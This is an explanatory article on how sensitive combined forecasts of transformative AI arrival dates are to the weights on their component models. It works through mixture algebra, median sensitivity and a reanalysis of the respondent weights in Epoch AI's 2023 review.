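# How sensitive combined forecasts of AI arrival dates are to the weights on their models

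## What is being combined, and what does a weight stand for?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To forecast when it will arrive, some researchers extrapolate the growth of computing power, some reason from how often comparable changes have happened in the past, and others collect the opinions of AI researchers or experienced forecasters. The research group Epoch AI reviewed ten such forecasts in 2023, and their median dates ranged from 2039 to after the year 3000.

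A reader who does not want to rely on one forecast can average several, using weights that someone has to choose, usually by judgment. A sensitivity analysis recomputes the average with different weights and records how much the result changes. If it barely changes, disagreements about the weights can be set aside, but if it changes by decades, the combined date depends as much on the choice of weights as on the models.

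### Reading an arrival-date distribution

A serious forecast of TAI is usually an arrival-date distribution rather than a single date. It gives, for every year, the probability that TAI will have arrived by then. Plotted by year, this probability forms a curve that starts near zero and rises. The curve can flatten but never fall, because if TAI has arrived by 2040, it has also arrived by 2050.

In the 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and biological evolution as yardsticks, and then when somebody could afford that much. The result is a curve that gives the probability of such a system arriving by each year. In Epoch AI's summary, that probability is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is the year the curve reaches 50%, which here is 2052. The chance of "not this century"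 is 100% minus the curve's value in 2100, or 22%.

Some curves do not reach 50% this century. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model treats the history of AI research as a string of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed. It gives a 6% chance of arrival by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so its median falls after 2100. Davidson's curve is close to Cotra's in 2030 but 58 percentage points below it in 2100.

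Published forecasts often give probabilities for only two or three dates, so a reviewer who combines them has to estimate the rest of each distribution. Epoch AI did this by fitting a gamma distribution to the known points, and warned that the result would misrepresent some beliefs. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to popularise the term TAI, gave "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted only the two later points, and the resulting curve gives a 24% chance by 2030. So part of what goes into a combined forecast may come from the reviewer's curve fitting, before anyone has chosen a weight.

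### The mixture

Each model or forecast that goes into the combination is a component. Its model weight is the share it gets, a number between 0 and 1, and all the weights together sum to 1. (The "weights" inside a neural network are something else entirely.) The simplest way to combine is a mixture, which statisticians also call a linear pool:

F(t) = w1·F1(t) + w2·F2(t) + ... + wn·Fn(t)

Here F1(t) is the first component's probability of arrival by year t, w1 is its weight, and F(t) is the combined probability. Suppose an invented model A has 60% by 2040, an invented model B has 10%, and A gets a weight of 0.7:

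0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 42% + 3% = 45%

Doing the same for every year gives a new rising curve, and the combined median is read from that curve as described above. A mixture averages probabilities, not dates. Averaging dates would not work with a component whose median lies beyond the year 3000, because that one date would dominate the average. Some other combining rules average odds instead of probabilities.

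### Credence in a model, or trust in a forecaster

A weight of 0.7 means something different for an explicit model than for a forecast that rests on people's judgment. For explicit models, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely the model's assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate. For judgment-based forecasts, it asked how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem. (A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time.) Both answers can be used as weights in the same formula, but the formula is much better justified for explicit models.

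Suppose model A assumes that today's methods will lead to TAI if companies keep scaling them up, while model B assumes that a new breakthrough has to come first. If someone gives A's assumption a 70% chance of being true and B's a 30% chance, probability theory requires them to multiply the chance of each assumption by the chance of TAI given that assumption, then add the results. This sum is the mixture, and its weights are the probabilities of the rival assumptions. Epoch AI gave this reasoning for using a mixture on its models.

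The argument requires exactly one of the rival assumptions to be true, and real collections of models don't quite meet that condition. Models can overlap. One component in the 2023 review dates the first detailed simulation of a whole human brain, with a median of 2064. That date could be right and TAI could still arrive earlier by another route. Collections can also leave gaps, since every model on the list may be wrong. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 hides this possibility. A person who gives each of five models a 10% chance of being roughly right believes there is an even chance that none of them is, but after rescaling, each model has a weight of 0.2 and the weights no longer reflect that doubt. One remedy is to add a catch-all component that reserves some weight for "none of these". Epoch AI called its weights a proxy for credence and asked readers not to take them too literally.

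When people's opinions are combined, a weight is usually interpreted as trust. In the simplest case in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020), Raquel and Quassim assign different probabilities to a claim, and Raquel moves some fraction of the way towards Quassim's. That fraction is the weight, and it expresses "something like the trust" that Raquel has in Quassim. This is vague, and *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) had already reviewed several competing interpretations. Romeijn proposes a more exact one. Under certain modelling assumptions, the weight equals the probability that the other person endorses a claim if it is true, minus the probability that they endorse it if it is false. If Quassim says yes to 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the weight is 0.5.

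Even so, trust does not lead to a mixture as directly as credence does. Romeijn reports that the philosophers Richard Bradley and Katie Steele criticize the formula for ignoring relations among experts. A weighted average treats two forecasters who reached the same number from the same report as if they had worked independently. TAI forecasts have this problem too. The judgment-based group in the 2023 review includes a personal forecast by Cotra, derived from an updated version of the biological anchors model, and one by Karnofsky, who drew on several of the explicit models. Epoch AI combined the judgment-based forecasts separately from the models, using a different rule.

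Debates about a model's weight should therefore focus on its assumptions. If the component is a person or a panel, they should focus on independence and track record, although nobody yet has a track record of predicting AI arrival dates.

### Why nobody can score the weights yet

Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy because they can check their forecasts every day. Models of when TAI will arrive can't be checked this way, because TAI has not arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the absence of any resolved forecast first among the calibration problems. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a related milestone, which the report defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) The report cites an older analysis of 95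 predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give knowledge of AI relative to skill at forecasting.

The waiting itself does carry a little information. Imagine two models with equal weights, one of which had a 20% chance of arrival by today and the other 2%. TAI has not arrived, an outcome to which the first model gave 80% and the second 98%. Updating on that moves the weights from 0.50 each to about 0.45 and 0.55. Years of silence have shifted the weights by five points, which is much less than the distance between two reasonable people's opinions. (Among the eight staff members whom Epoch AI asked, the weight on biological anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83.)

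The best test so far of whether short-range accuracy can stand in for the missing record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 participants forecast threats to humanity. They were a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with the participants' views on long-term risk. The test concerned beliefs about catastrophe, not arrival dates, so it bears on TAI forecasts only by analogy, but it weakens the case for setting weights by short-range accuracy.

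In the same results, how the two groups compare depends on which questions are counted. Over all 38, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. On four measures of AI progress, however, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and also found that the superforecasters had underestimated it more than the AI experts had, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

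This seems a fair reason to move some weight from slow forecasters to fast ones, though it is harder to say how much. The evidence for reweighting models is weaker still. Davidson's method yields no predictions about benchmarks, so a surprising year on benchmarks doesn't count against it as it would against a superforecaster. A sceptic can also accept that AI is improving faster than expected and still doubt that this will soon lead to another Industrial Revolution. That doubt explains much of the difference between the slow and fast components, and the accuracy of short-range forecasts does not resolve it.

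### Components that forecast different things

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that forecasts of advanced AI often define what they are forecasting in slightly different ways. Better track records would not solve this problem, and a small difference in definition can change a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues give an example from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which sounds almost the same, was 2116, 69 years later.

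The forecasts of 2026 differ just as much in their targets. Lee (2026) compares several in the Korean-language article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"). The *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median is 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The gap between 2028 and 2050 exists partly because the forecasters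 disagree about AI and partly because a coding milestone comes earlier than one for nearly all non-physical work.

Forecasts can also assume different conditions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A forecast that allows for such a slowdown should give later dates, even if its author agrees with the group on every technical point.

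If an analyst mixes forecasts like these without adjusting them, the combined curve doesn't describe any single event. Moving weight from one component to another then changes the question as well as the answer, and a sensitivity analysis will count the whole shift as disagreement about AI. Translating every component to one milestone first is cleaner, though it also takes judgment. Epoch AI left its components as they were and told readers to treat the aggregates with extra caution.

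### Changing a weight and changing a parameter

A weight is a model's share of the combined forecast. It differs from a parameter, which is a quantity within a model, such as the estimate of the brain's computing power in biological anchors or the year in which Davidson's string of failed attempts begins. When an analyst changes the weights, each model's curve stays the same, whereas changing a parameter alters the curve itself. According to Sarma and colleagues, modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the date by decades.

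Reweighting can move a combined forecast only so far, because in any given year a mixture must lie between its lowest and highest components. The five explicit models in the 2023 review give probabilities of TAI by 2050 ranging from 8% to 47%, so no set of weights on those five can produce 60%. Reaching 60% requires changing a parameter or adding another model. The line between reweighting and changing a model is a little blurred in practice, because some models are mixtures themselves. Biological anchors is a weighted combination of several yardsticks, and the AI Futures Project combines three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, with each forecaster setting their own weights.

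Analysts have a few standard tools for seeing how the weights affect a combined forecast. A weight sweep recomputes the forecast while one or more weights move through a range. A tornado plot is a bar chart that shows how far the result moves when each input in turn goes from its low value to its high one, with the longest bar on top. A breakeven weight is the weight at which a stated conclusion, such as "TAI is more likely than not by 2050", flips, or at which a different choice becomes the best one. An interactive tool is a web page or notebook where readers can enter their own numbers and see how the forecast changes.

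## How does a combined date respond when one weight changes?

A weight sweep takes nothing more than a spreadsheet, but some algebra explains its results, in particular why a small change of weight can barely affect an early probability and still move the median by years. Two invented models are enough to show this. Each gives TAI the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not arrived yet, which makes its arrival-date distribution exponential. Model A has a median of 4 years from now, or a chance of about 16% a year. Model B has a median of 40 years, or about 1.7% a year. Their curves, with t in years from now, are:

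FA(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/4)

FB(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/40)

### Which models lose the weight?

Weights sum to 1, so raising one means lowering at least one other. With two models, A and B, raising A's weight lowers B's by the same amount. With three or more, the analyst has to decide how to divide the reduction among the others, and the usual choice is to shrink them all in proportion. Suppose A has a weight of 0.5, B has 0.3 and a third model, C, has 0.2. Raising A to 0.6 leaves 0.4 for the other two, down from 0.5. Each keeps four fifths of its weight, so B falls to 0.24 and C to 0.16.

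The same problem arises in Bayesian networks, which are models built from many linked probabilities. The method is called proportional covariation there, and *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes it as the gold standard. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) reports that in some simple cases it keeps the new distribution as close as possible to the old one, which is one argument for using it. Alternatives include a uniform scheme, which divides the remainder equally among the other components, and an order-preserving scheme, which keeps their ranking intact. More generally, *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) explains that an analyst can divide the remainder in any fixed shares. The choice of scheme can determine which results a sweep can reach. In a worked example from the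 2019 paper, the proportional and uniform schemes both reached a target probability once the varied parameter rose to about 0.6, but the order-preserving scheme could not reach it because it limits how far the parameter can go.

The effect of raising one model's weight also depends on which other weights fall to compensate. Suppose models A, B and C give 82%, 16% and 50% chances of arrival within ten years. Raising A's weight by 0.1 adds 5.3 percentage points to the combined probability if the weights on B and C shrink in proportion, 6.6 points if only B's weight falls, and 3.2 points if only C's does. An analyst who reports how much A's weight matters should therefore also report which weights were reduced. The formulas below assume proportional shrinking.

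### Probabilities move in a straight line

Pick one component, i, with weight wi. Let R(t) be the weighted average of all the other components, with their weights scaled up to sum to 1. The mixture is then a combination of just two curves:

F(t) = wi·Fi(t) + (1 − wi)·R(t)

Now raise component i's weight by d. Shrinking the others in proportion keeps the ratios between them the same, so R(t) does not change. Only the split between Fi and R does:

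new F(t) = (wi + d)·Fi(t) + (1 − wi − d)·R(t)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change in the combined probability:

change in F(t) = d·(Fi(t) − R(t))

For any given year, the bracket is a fixed number, so doubling d doubles the change, whatever the component's starting weight. In the example, A gives a 40.5% chance of arrival within 3 years and B gives 5.1%. The combined chance therefore rises linearly from 5% to 41% as A's weight goes from 0 to 1, or about 0.35 percentage points for each percentage point of weight.

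Two points determine a straight line, so an analyst can draw the whole sweep for "within 3 years" after computing its two ends. Breakeven weights are just as easy to compute. For arrival within ten years to be more likely than not, A's weight must exceed (50 − 15.9) / (82.3 − 15.9), or about 0.51.

If a forecast is conditional, it follows a curve rather than a straight line as one weight changes. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* gives the general result for Bayesian networks as a ratio of two linear functions. The same would apply to a forecast such as "the chance of arrival within ten years, given that nothing happens in the first five", because the weights affect both the probability of the event and the probability of the condition.

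### The median follows a curve

Call the combined median m, so that:

F(m) = 0.5

If component i gains a little weight, d, the curve at the old median moves up or down by d·(Fi(m) − R(m)), as before. It no longer passes through 50% there, so the median has to shift until it does. How far depends on how steep the curve is. Let f(m) be the combined density at the median, meaning the probability that the curve gains per year at that point. A shift of one year recovers f(m), so the shift needed is:

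change in m ≈ −d·(Fi(m) − R(m)) / f(m)

The minus sign is there because a higher curve reaches 50% sooner. At equal weights, the combined median in the example is 10.4 years. By then A has reached 83.5% and B 16.5%, a gap of 67 points. Moving one percentage point of weight from B to A raises the combined curve at that date by 0.67 points, to 50.67%. The curve is rising about 2.15 points a year there, so the median moves earlier by 0.67 / 2.15, or about 0.3 years.

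The formula is already known in statistics. *Conditional Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantile Sensitivities* (Fu, Hong and Hu, 2009) derives the general rule for any parameter in the same way, by differentiating both sides of the equation that defines the percentile. *Unconditional Quantile Regressions* (Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux, 2009) states it for two groups of workers, where the "weight" is the share who belong to a union. When that share grows, the median wage changes at a rate equal to union members' chance of earning more than the current median minus non-members' chance, divided by the density of all wages at that point. The same rule applies to any other percentile. *Minimum Wasserstein Distance Estimator under Finite Location-scale Mixtures* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) gives −Fi(m) / f(m) instead, because it varies one weight without adjusting the rest. Reducing the other weights to keep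 the total at 1 restores the R(m) term.

The combined median date is sensitive to a change in one weight when the models disagree about how likely arrival is by that date and the combined forecast puts little probability near it. The full sweep shows how much each factor contributes.

| Weight on A | Chance within 3 years | Combined median (years) | Gap between A and B at the median (points) | Density at the median (points per year) | Shift of the median per point of weight (years) |
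|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 40.0 | 49.9 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 12.2% | 27.3 | 61.4 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 19.3% | 14.4 | 69.7 | 1.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 10.4 | 67.0 | 2.15 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 26.4% | 7.9 | 61.9 | 3.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 33.4% | 5.3 | 51.5 | 5.82 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 4.0 | 43.3 | 8.66 | 0.05 |

The gap stays between 43 and 70 points throughout, while the density grows tenfold, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the density. The median is most sensitive when A has about a quarter of the weight, where each percentage point of weight moves it by 0.7 years. Near a weight of 1, a percentage point moves it by less than three weeks. Changing A's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the median by almost 13 years, while changing it from 0.6 to 0.8 moves it by less than three. Testing the weights near only one starting point can therefore understate how much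 they matter.

The approximation is meant for small changes. For a move from 0.5 to 0.4 it predicts a median of 13.5 years, but the true figure is 14.4, because the curve flattens between the old and new medians. For large changes, an exact version divides the same gap at the starting point by the new mixture's density at some point between the two dates. *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization* (2021) uses this version to measure how far a mixture's percentile lies from that of one component. Here the density is about 1.66 points a year, and 6.7 / 1.66 gives the full shift of 4 years. The formula does not specify in advance where to measure the density, so in practice one recomputes the median.

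The same derivation gives the sensitivity of any other percentile if one half is replaced with that percentile. At equal weights, the combined curve reaches 10% after 1.1 years and 90% after 93 years. Shifting one point of weight moves the 10% date by about a week and the 90% date by more than a year. The late end of a forecast range can therefore be far more sensitive to the weights than the early end.

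### Two limits on what reweighting can do

Whatever the weights, the combined median lies between the earliest and latest component medians. At the earliest median, no component's probability of arrival is above 50%, so their weighted average isn't either. At the latest, every component's probability is at least 50%, so the average is too. The combined probability must therefore reach 50% between those two dates. Zhang and Chen prove the same result for every percentile.

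Most mixtures have no simple formula for the median, but it can be found by repeatedly halving the range between the lowest and highest of the models' medians. For A and B at equal weights, the search starts between 4 and 40 years. At the midpoint, 22 years, the combined probability is 65%, so the median must be earlier. At 13 years the probability is 55%, so the median is earlier still. At 8.5 years it is 45%, so the median is later, and at 10.75 years it is 51%, so the median is slightly earlier. After four steps, the 36-year range has narrowed to between 8.5 and 10.75 years.

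The same bound, applied to component i and the average of the rest, places the combined median between their two medians. At that date, whichever has the earlier median has reached a probability of at least 50%, and the other at most 50%. If component i gains weight and the others shrink in proportion, the combined median therefore moves towards component i's own median or stays where it is.

*Finite Mixture of Birnbaum-Saunders distributions using the k bumps algorithm* (2017) shows the pattern outside AI forecasting, in a table of mixtures of Birnbaum-Saunders distributions, which describe how long materials last before they fail from fatigue. The table mixes a component whose median is 3 with one whose median is 7. When the components are broad, raising the weight on the first from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the combined median from 5.77 to 5.18 to 4.65. When they are narrower, it falls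 from 6.26 to 5.75 to 5.07. All six values lie between 3 and 7, because a combined median must lie between the component medians. In the narrower case, the second step is larger than the first because the median is moving into the range between the components, where the mixture has little probability.

The other limit applies to probabilities. If an analyst moves a total weight of d from some components to others, the combined probability for any year changes by at most d times the gap between the highest and lowest component probabilities for that year. This is because the components that gain weight add at most d times the highest probability, while those that lose weight subtract at least d times the lowest. The change reaches this limit when all of d moves from the lowest component to the highest.

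This gives a quick check before any computing. In Epoch AI's 2023 review, the highest and lowest of the five explicit models' probabilities of arrival by 2050 are 39 percentage points apart, so moving a fifth of the total weight among the models can change the combined probability by at most 7.8 points. For A and B, moving a tenth of the weight from one to the other changes the combined probability of arrival within 3 years by about 3.5 points, and no reweighting can change it by more than 35.5 points.

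The combined median can shift by more than d times the gap between the component medians. A and B have medians 36 years apart, and moving A's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shifts the combined median by 12.9 years, which is more than a fifth of that gap (7.2 years).

### A median in years that no model favours

*Quantile of a Mixture* (Bernard and Vanduffel, 2014) gives an explicit expression for any percentile of a two-part mixture. It uses the fact that the combined median is a different percentile of each component, and that the weighted average of those percentiles is 50. In the example at equal weights, the combined median of 10.4 years is the 84th percentile of A and the 16th percentile of B. If A is right, arrival has probably happened long before then, and if B is right, it is probably still decades away. A summary that gives only the median does not show this disagreement.

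The effect is weaker with exponential curves, which spread some probability over every year, and much stronger with narrower forecasts. If the medians stay at 4 and 40 years, but A is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 year and B is one with a standard deviation of 5 years, the combined median at equal weights is exactly 10 years. That is six standard deviations from the centre of either model, so both give almost no chance of arrival around that date. The median is 6.1 years with a weight of 0.51 on A and 29.7 years with 0.49. Shifting two percentage points of weight therefore moves the median by more than 23 years, but changes the chance of arrival within 3 years by only about 0.3 percentage points.

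This comes from averaging probabilities. When *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) averages two normal distributions this way, the result has two peaks, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) warns that such an average, called a linear pool, may have several. Other combining rules can put a single peak in between, which has its own problems. According to *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024), extra peaks can appear when the components lie far apart relative to their spread, and some of the usual summary figures then become questionable. It measures the separation by dividing the density at the lower peak by the lowest density between the peaks. For the two bell-shaped forecasts, that ratio is more than ten million.

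In the extreme case, no probability lies between the models' forecasts. The combined curve is flat across that gap, the density there is zero, and the formula for the median fails. If the flat stretch is at exactly 50%, any date on it splits the probability in half. Bernard and Vanduffel by convention take the earliest such date as the median, and an arbitrarily small change in weight can move the median across the whole gap.

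When the median falls in a valley, arrival is still equally likely before and after it, but it is a mistake to read the median as the date around which to expect TAI. *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models* (2011) points out that the mean can also fall where there is little probability, and proposes reporting all of the peaks. That seems a good habit for arrival dates whenever the components are far apart, because "about 4 years or about 40, with even odds" is much harder to misunderstand than "10 years".

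### When a model allows for "never"

So far both curves eventually reach 100%. A model can also leave some probability for TAI never arriving, and then its curve levels off below 100%. Suppose B gives a 60% chance of "never" and keeps its old curve for the remaining 40%. At equal weights, the chance of arrival within 3 years drops only slightly, from 22.8% to 21.3%, while the combined median rises from 10.4 to 14.1 years. As A loses weight, the median rises much further, to 32 years at a weight of 0.4, 72 years at 0.3 and 160 years at 0.2. Once A's weight is down to one sixth, the probability of "never" in the mixture is 5/6 × 60%, which is 50%. The combined curve then doesn't reach 50% in any finite year, so the median is infinite by the convention in Bernard and Vanduffel.

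The first bound still holds, but the changed B has no finite median, so the upper end of the range is infinity and the bound no longer limits how late the combined date can be. By the formula, each further point of weight shifts the date more than the last, because the combined curve's density approaches zero as the curve levels off near 50%, while A and B still disagree.

Statisticians study how much bad data can distort an estimate, and the same question applies to a single component of a combined forecast. Yohai and Zamar (2004) note in *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* that the median generally stays close to its original value when an arbitrary second distribution replaces less than half of the original one. An estimate's breakdown point is the largest fraction of such replacement it can tolerate before it becomes arbitrarily unreliable, and *Projection depth for functional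 data* (2026) uses it as a measure of robustness. The ordinary median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for any estimate that moves along with the data when they all shift by the same amount.

An earlier paper under the same main title, *Projection depth for functional data* (2025), shows that if an arbitrary component has a weight e below one half, the new median cannot lie beyond the old distribution's quantile at 1/2 + e. If A has a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 goes to any model at all, the combined median can't be later than A's 70th percentile, which is 6.9 years. The exact worst case is 5.7 years, which occurs when the other component contributes nothing and A has to supply the whole 50%, so that 0.8·FA(t) = 0.5. With B as the second component, the combined median was 5.3 years. At that weight, changing the slow model's median from 40 years to 4,000 years, or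 to never, would therefore have little effect on the combined median.

At a weight of 0.6 on A, the worst case is 10.3 years, compared with 7.9 for the original B. At 0.5, the worst case has no limit. The reassuring results about the median therefore apply when the slow or "never" component has clearly less than half of the weight. Weights on AI forecasts are often closer to even, and then the exact size of a "never" probability can matter more than anything else about the slow model.

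Switching to the mean would not help. The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the component means, so it changes linearly with the weight, by about half a year per point of weight for the original A and B. But any probability of "never" makes the mean infinite.

The weight on "never" can also change as evidence comes in. An example from the discussion of Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* starts with 20% on "AGI is impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the first attempt a one-in-two chance and lowers the odds after every failure. Because that rule makes early success likely, updating on the decades without AGI raises the weight on "impossible" to 92% by 2020, which leaves a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036 and no finite median. If the first attempt has a 1 in 100 chance instead, the same decades raise that weight much less.

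## How far did Epoch AI's combined forecast move under different weights?

People who publish a combined forecast rarely print the weights that each of them would have chosen, but Epoch AI did in its January 2023 review. The review gives every component's probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with the weights of eight staff members, whom it calls Respondents 1 to 8, so readers can redo the calculation by hand for each respondent. The dates below are out of date because the Metaculus entry, for example, is from October 2022, and AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. The same arithmetic would still apply to newer forecasts.

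### From eight opinions to two medians

Epoch AI rescaled each person's credences in the models to sum to 1 and then averaged them across the team. For the five explicit models, the review gives these figures:

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 | 0.14–0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.08–0.50 |
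| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 | 0–0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 | 0–0.07 |

The phase transitions model estimates when the world economy will next jump to a much faster mode of growth, based on how many times it doubled in size between past jumps. The insights-based model combines a guess at what fraction of the necessary discoveries people have already made with the assumption that the rest will come at the steady rate seen since 1945. Epoch AI classes these two models and semi-informative priors as "outside-view" models, which rely on broad historical rates. It classes biological anchors and whole brain emulation as "inside-view" models, which rely on details such as the cost of computing.

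Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each model's known points, following the method of a 2022 survey of AI researchers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that such a curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three. In one bad case from the survey's 2023 edition, a researcher gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. A gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent any chance that the milestone never happens.

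Epoch AI then combined the five models as a mixture and got a median of 2089, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2032 and a 90% chance by 3022. The 3022 date depends heavily on how the fitted curves behave centuries from now. For the five judgment-based forecasts, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2045, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2107.

Applying the average weights to the table above gives 6% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, while Epoch AI published 8%, 27% and 54% for its mixture. Rounding is too small to account for the differences. The 8% is especially odd because it equals the highest of the five models' probabilities for 2030, and a mixture can only match its highest model if that model has all the weight.

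The likely cause is the curve fitting. Epoch AI's table gives a model's own numbers where they exist and fitted ones elsewhere, while the combination uses fitted curves throughout. The two kinds of number disagree in the row for the phase transitions model, which lists 10% by 2042 but only 8% by 2050, and no single rising curve can fit both. Adamczewski found that the choice of curve made a minimal difference to the combined results of the 2023 survey, but that survey had a great many respondents. Errors from a poor fit are less likely to cancel out with only five components, one of which has half the weight. The calculations below use the tabulated points, so their baseline is 51% by 2100 rather than 54%.

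### Eight people, eight forecasts

The next table replaces the average weights with each person's own. (Some of the printed rows sum to 0.99 or 1.01, and the calculation rescales them to 1.)

| Respondent | Weight on biological anchors | Weight on both inside-view models | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 7.2% | 38.1% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 6.6% | 26.2% | 45.7% |
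| 3 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 7.4% | 40.9% | 68.7% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 6.2% | 25.0% | 44.0% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 4.9% | 15.9% | 32.8% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 6.8% | 35.5% | 61.6% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 6.2% | 27.9% | 48.5% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 6.1% | 27.5% | 49.5% |

Depending on the weights, the combined probability of TAI is about 5% to 7% by 2030, 16% to 41% by 2050, and 33% to 69% by 2100. The choice of weights therefore made little difference to whether TAI looked likely this decade. The same weights produce wider ranges for later dates because the models are further apart, by 7 percentage points in 2030, 39 in 2050 and 73 in 2100.

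Only three of the eight respondents (1, 3 and 6) have a median before 2100. A straight line between their values for 2050 and 2100 puts those medians at roughly 2072, 2066 and 2078. Respondents 7 and 8 are about a point short of 50% in 2100, and Respondent 5 is far short. Even if both inside-view models had reached 100%, the outside-view models would have to average about 37% for Respondent 5's combined probability to reach 50%, and in 2100 they are at around 20%. The eight sets of weights give probabilities for 2030 that are within three points of each other, but medians that range from the 2060s to far beyond 2100.

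Small changes in weights can move Epoch AI's published median of 2089 by years because the combined probability rises slowly after that date, from 50% in 2089 to 54% in 2100, or about 0.36 points a year. The biological anchors model gives 78% by 2100 and the other four models average 24%, so moving one percentage point of weight to biological anchors raises the combined probability by about 0.54 points. This makes the median about a year and a half earlier (0.54 divided by 0.36). Respondents 7 and 8 gave biological anchors weights only three percentage points apart, yet their medians would differ by more than four years if their weights were otherwise the same.

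According to Epoch AI, respondents differed mainly in how strongly they preferred the inside view to the outside view. A respondent's total weight on the inside-view models, regardless of how they divided it, is enough to estimate their combined forecast closely. At the average weights, the two inside-view models together give a 79% probability by 2100, and the three outside-view models together give 20%. Weighting those two figures by Respondent 2's totals gives 0.44 × 79% + 0.56 × 20%, or about 46%, compared with 45.7% from the full calculation. The estimate is within one percentage point of the full calculation for all eight respondents.

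The differences between people's five weights thus reflect a single disagreement about how far to trust models built from computing costs and similar details (the inside view) when broad historical rates (the outside view) suggest a later arrival. The combined forecast's median date is in this century if the inside view gets more than about 0.51 of the weight. Epoch AI described its team as split between people who weight the two approaches equally and people who favour the inside view, but Respondent 5 gave the outside view 0.79 and fits neither group.

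### The judgment-based forecasts barely move

The same eight people also weighted five judgment-based forecasts: a survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecasting team Samotsvety, and the personal forecasts of Cotra and Karnofsky. Their weights again varied widely, from 0.24 to 0.55 for Samotsvety and from 0.05 to 0.47 for Cotra. Yet a linear average of these forecasts, like the one used for the models, gives a probability by 2050 of between 54% and 59% under every respondent's weights, so all eight medians fall before 2050.

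The weights matter less here because the forecasts are closer together. Their probabilities of AI arriving by 2050 range from 40% to 63%, and the three with the most weight give 60%, 60% and 63%, so moving weight among those three hardly changes the combined probability. By 2100, the eight combined probabilities range from 83% to 89%, compared with 33% to 69% for the models.

For 2030, however, the judgment-based average varies more than the model-based one. The model-based average runs only from 5% to 7%, while the judgment-based average runs from 21% to 27% because the forecasts in it range from 12% to 29%. Respondent 3's weights give the lowest judgment-based figure because almost half the weight went to Cotra, whose forecast for 2030 was 15%. The weights on people therefore matter more for early arrival than the weights on models, although six points is still a small difference.

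None of this makes the judgment-based median more accurate, because these forecasts are not independent and reweighting them cannot correct a mistake they share.

### A tornado plot of the weights

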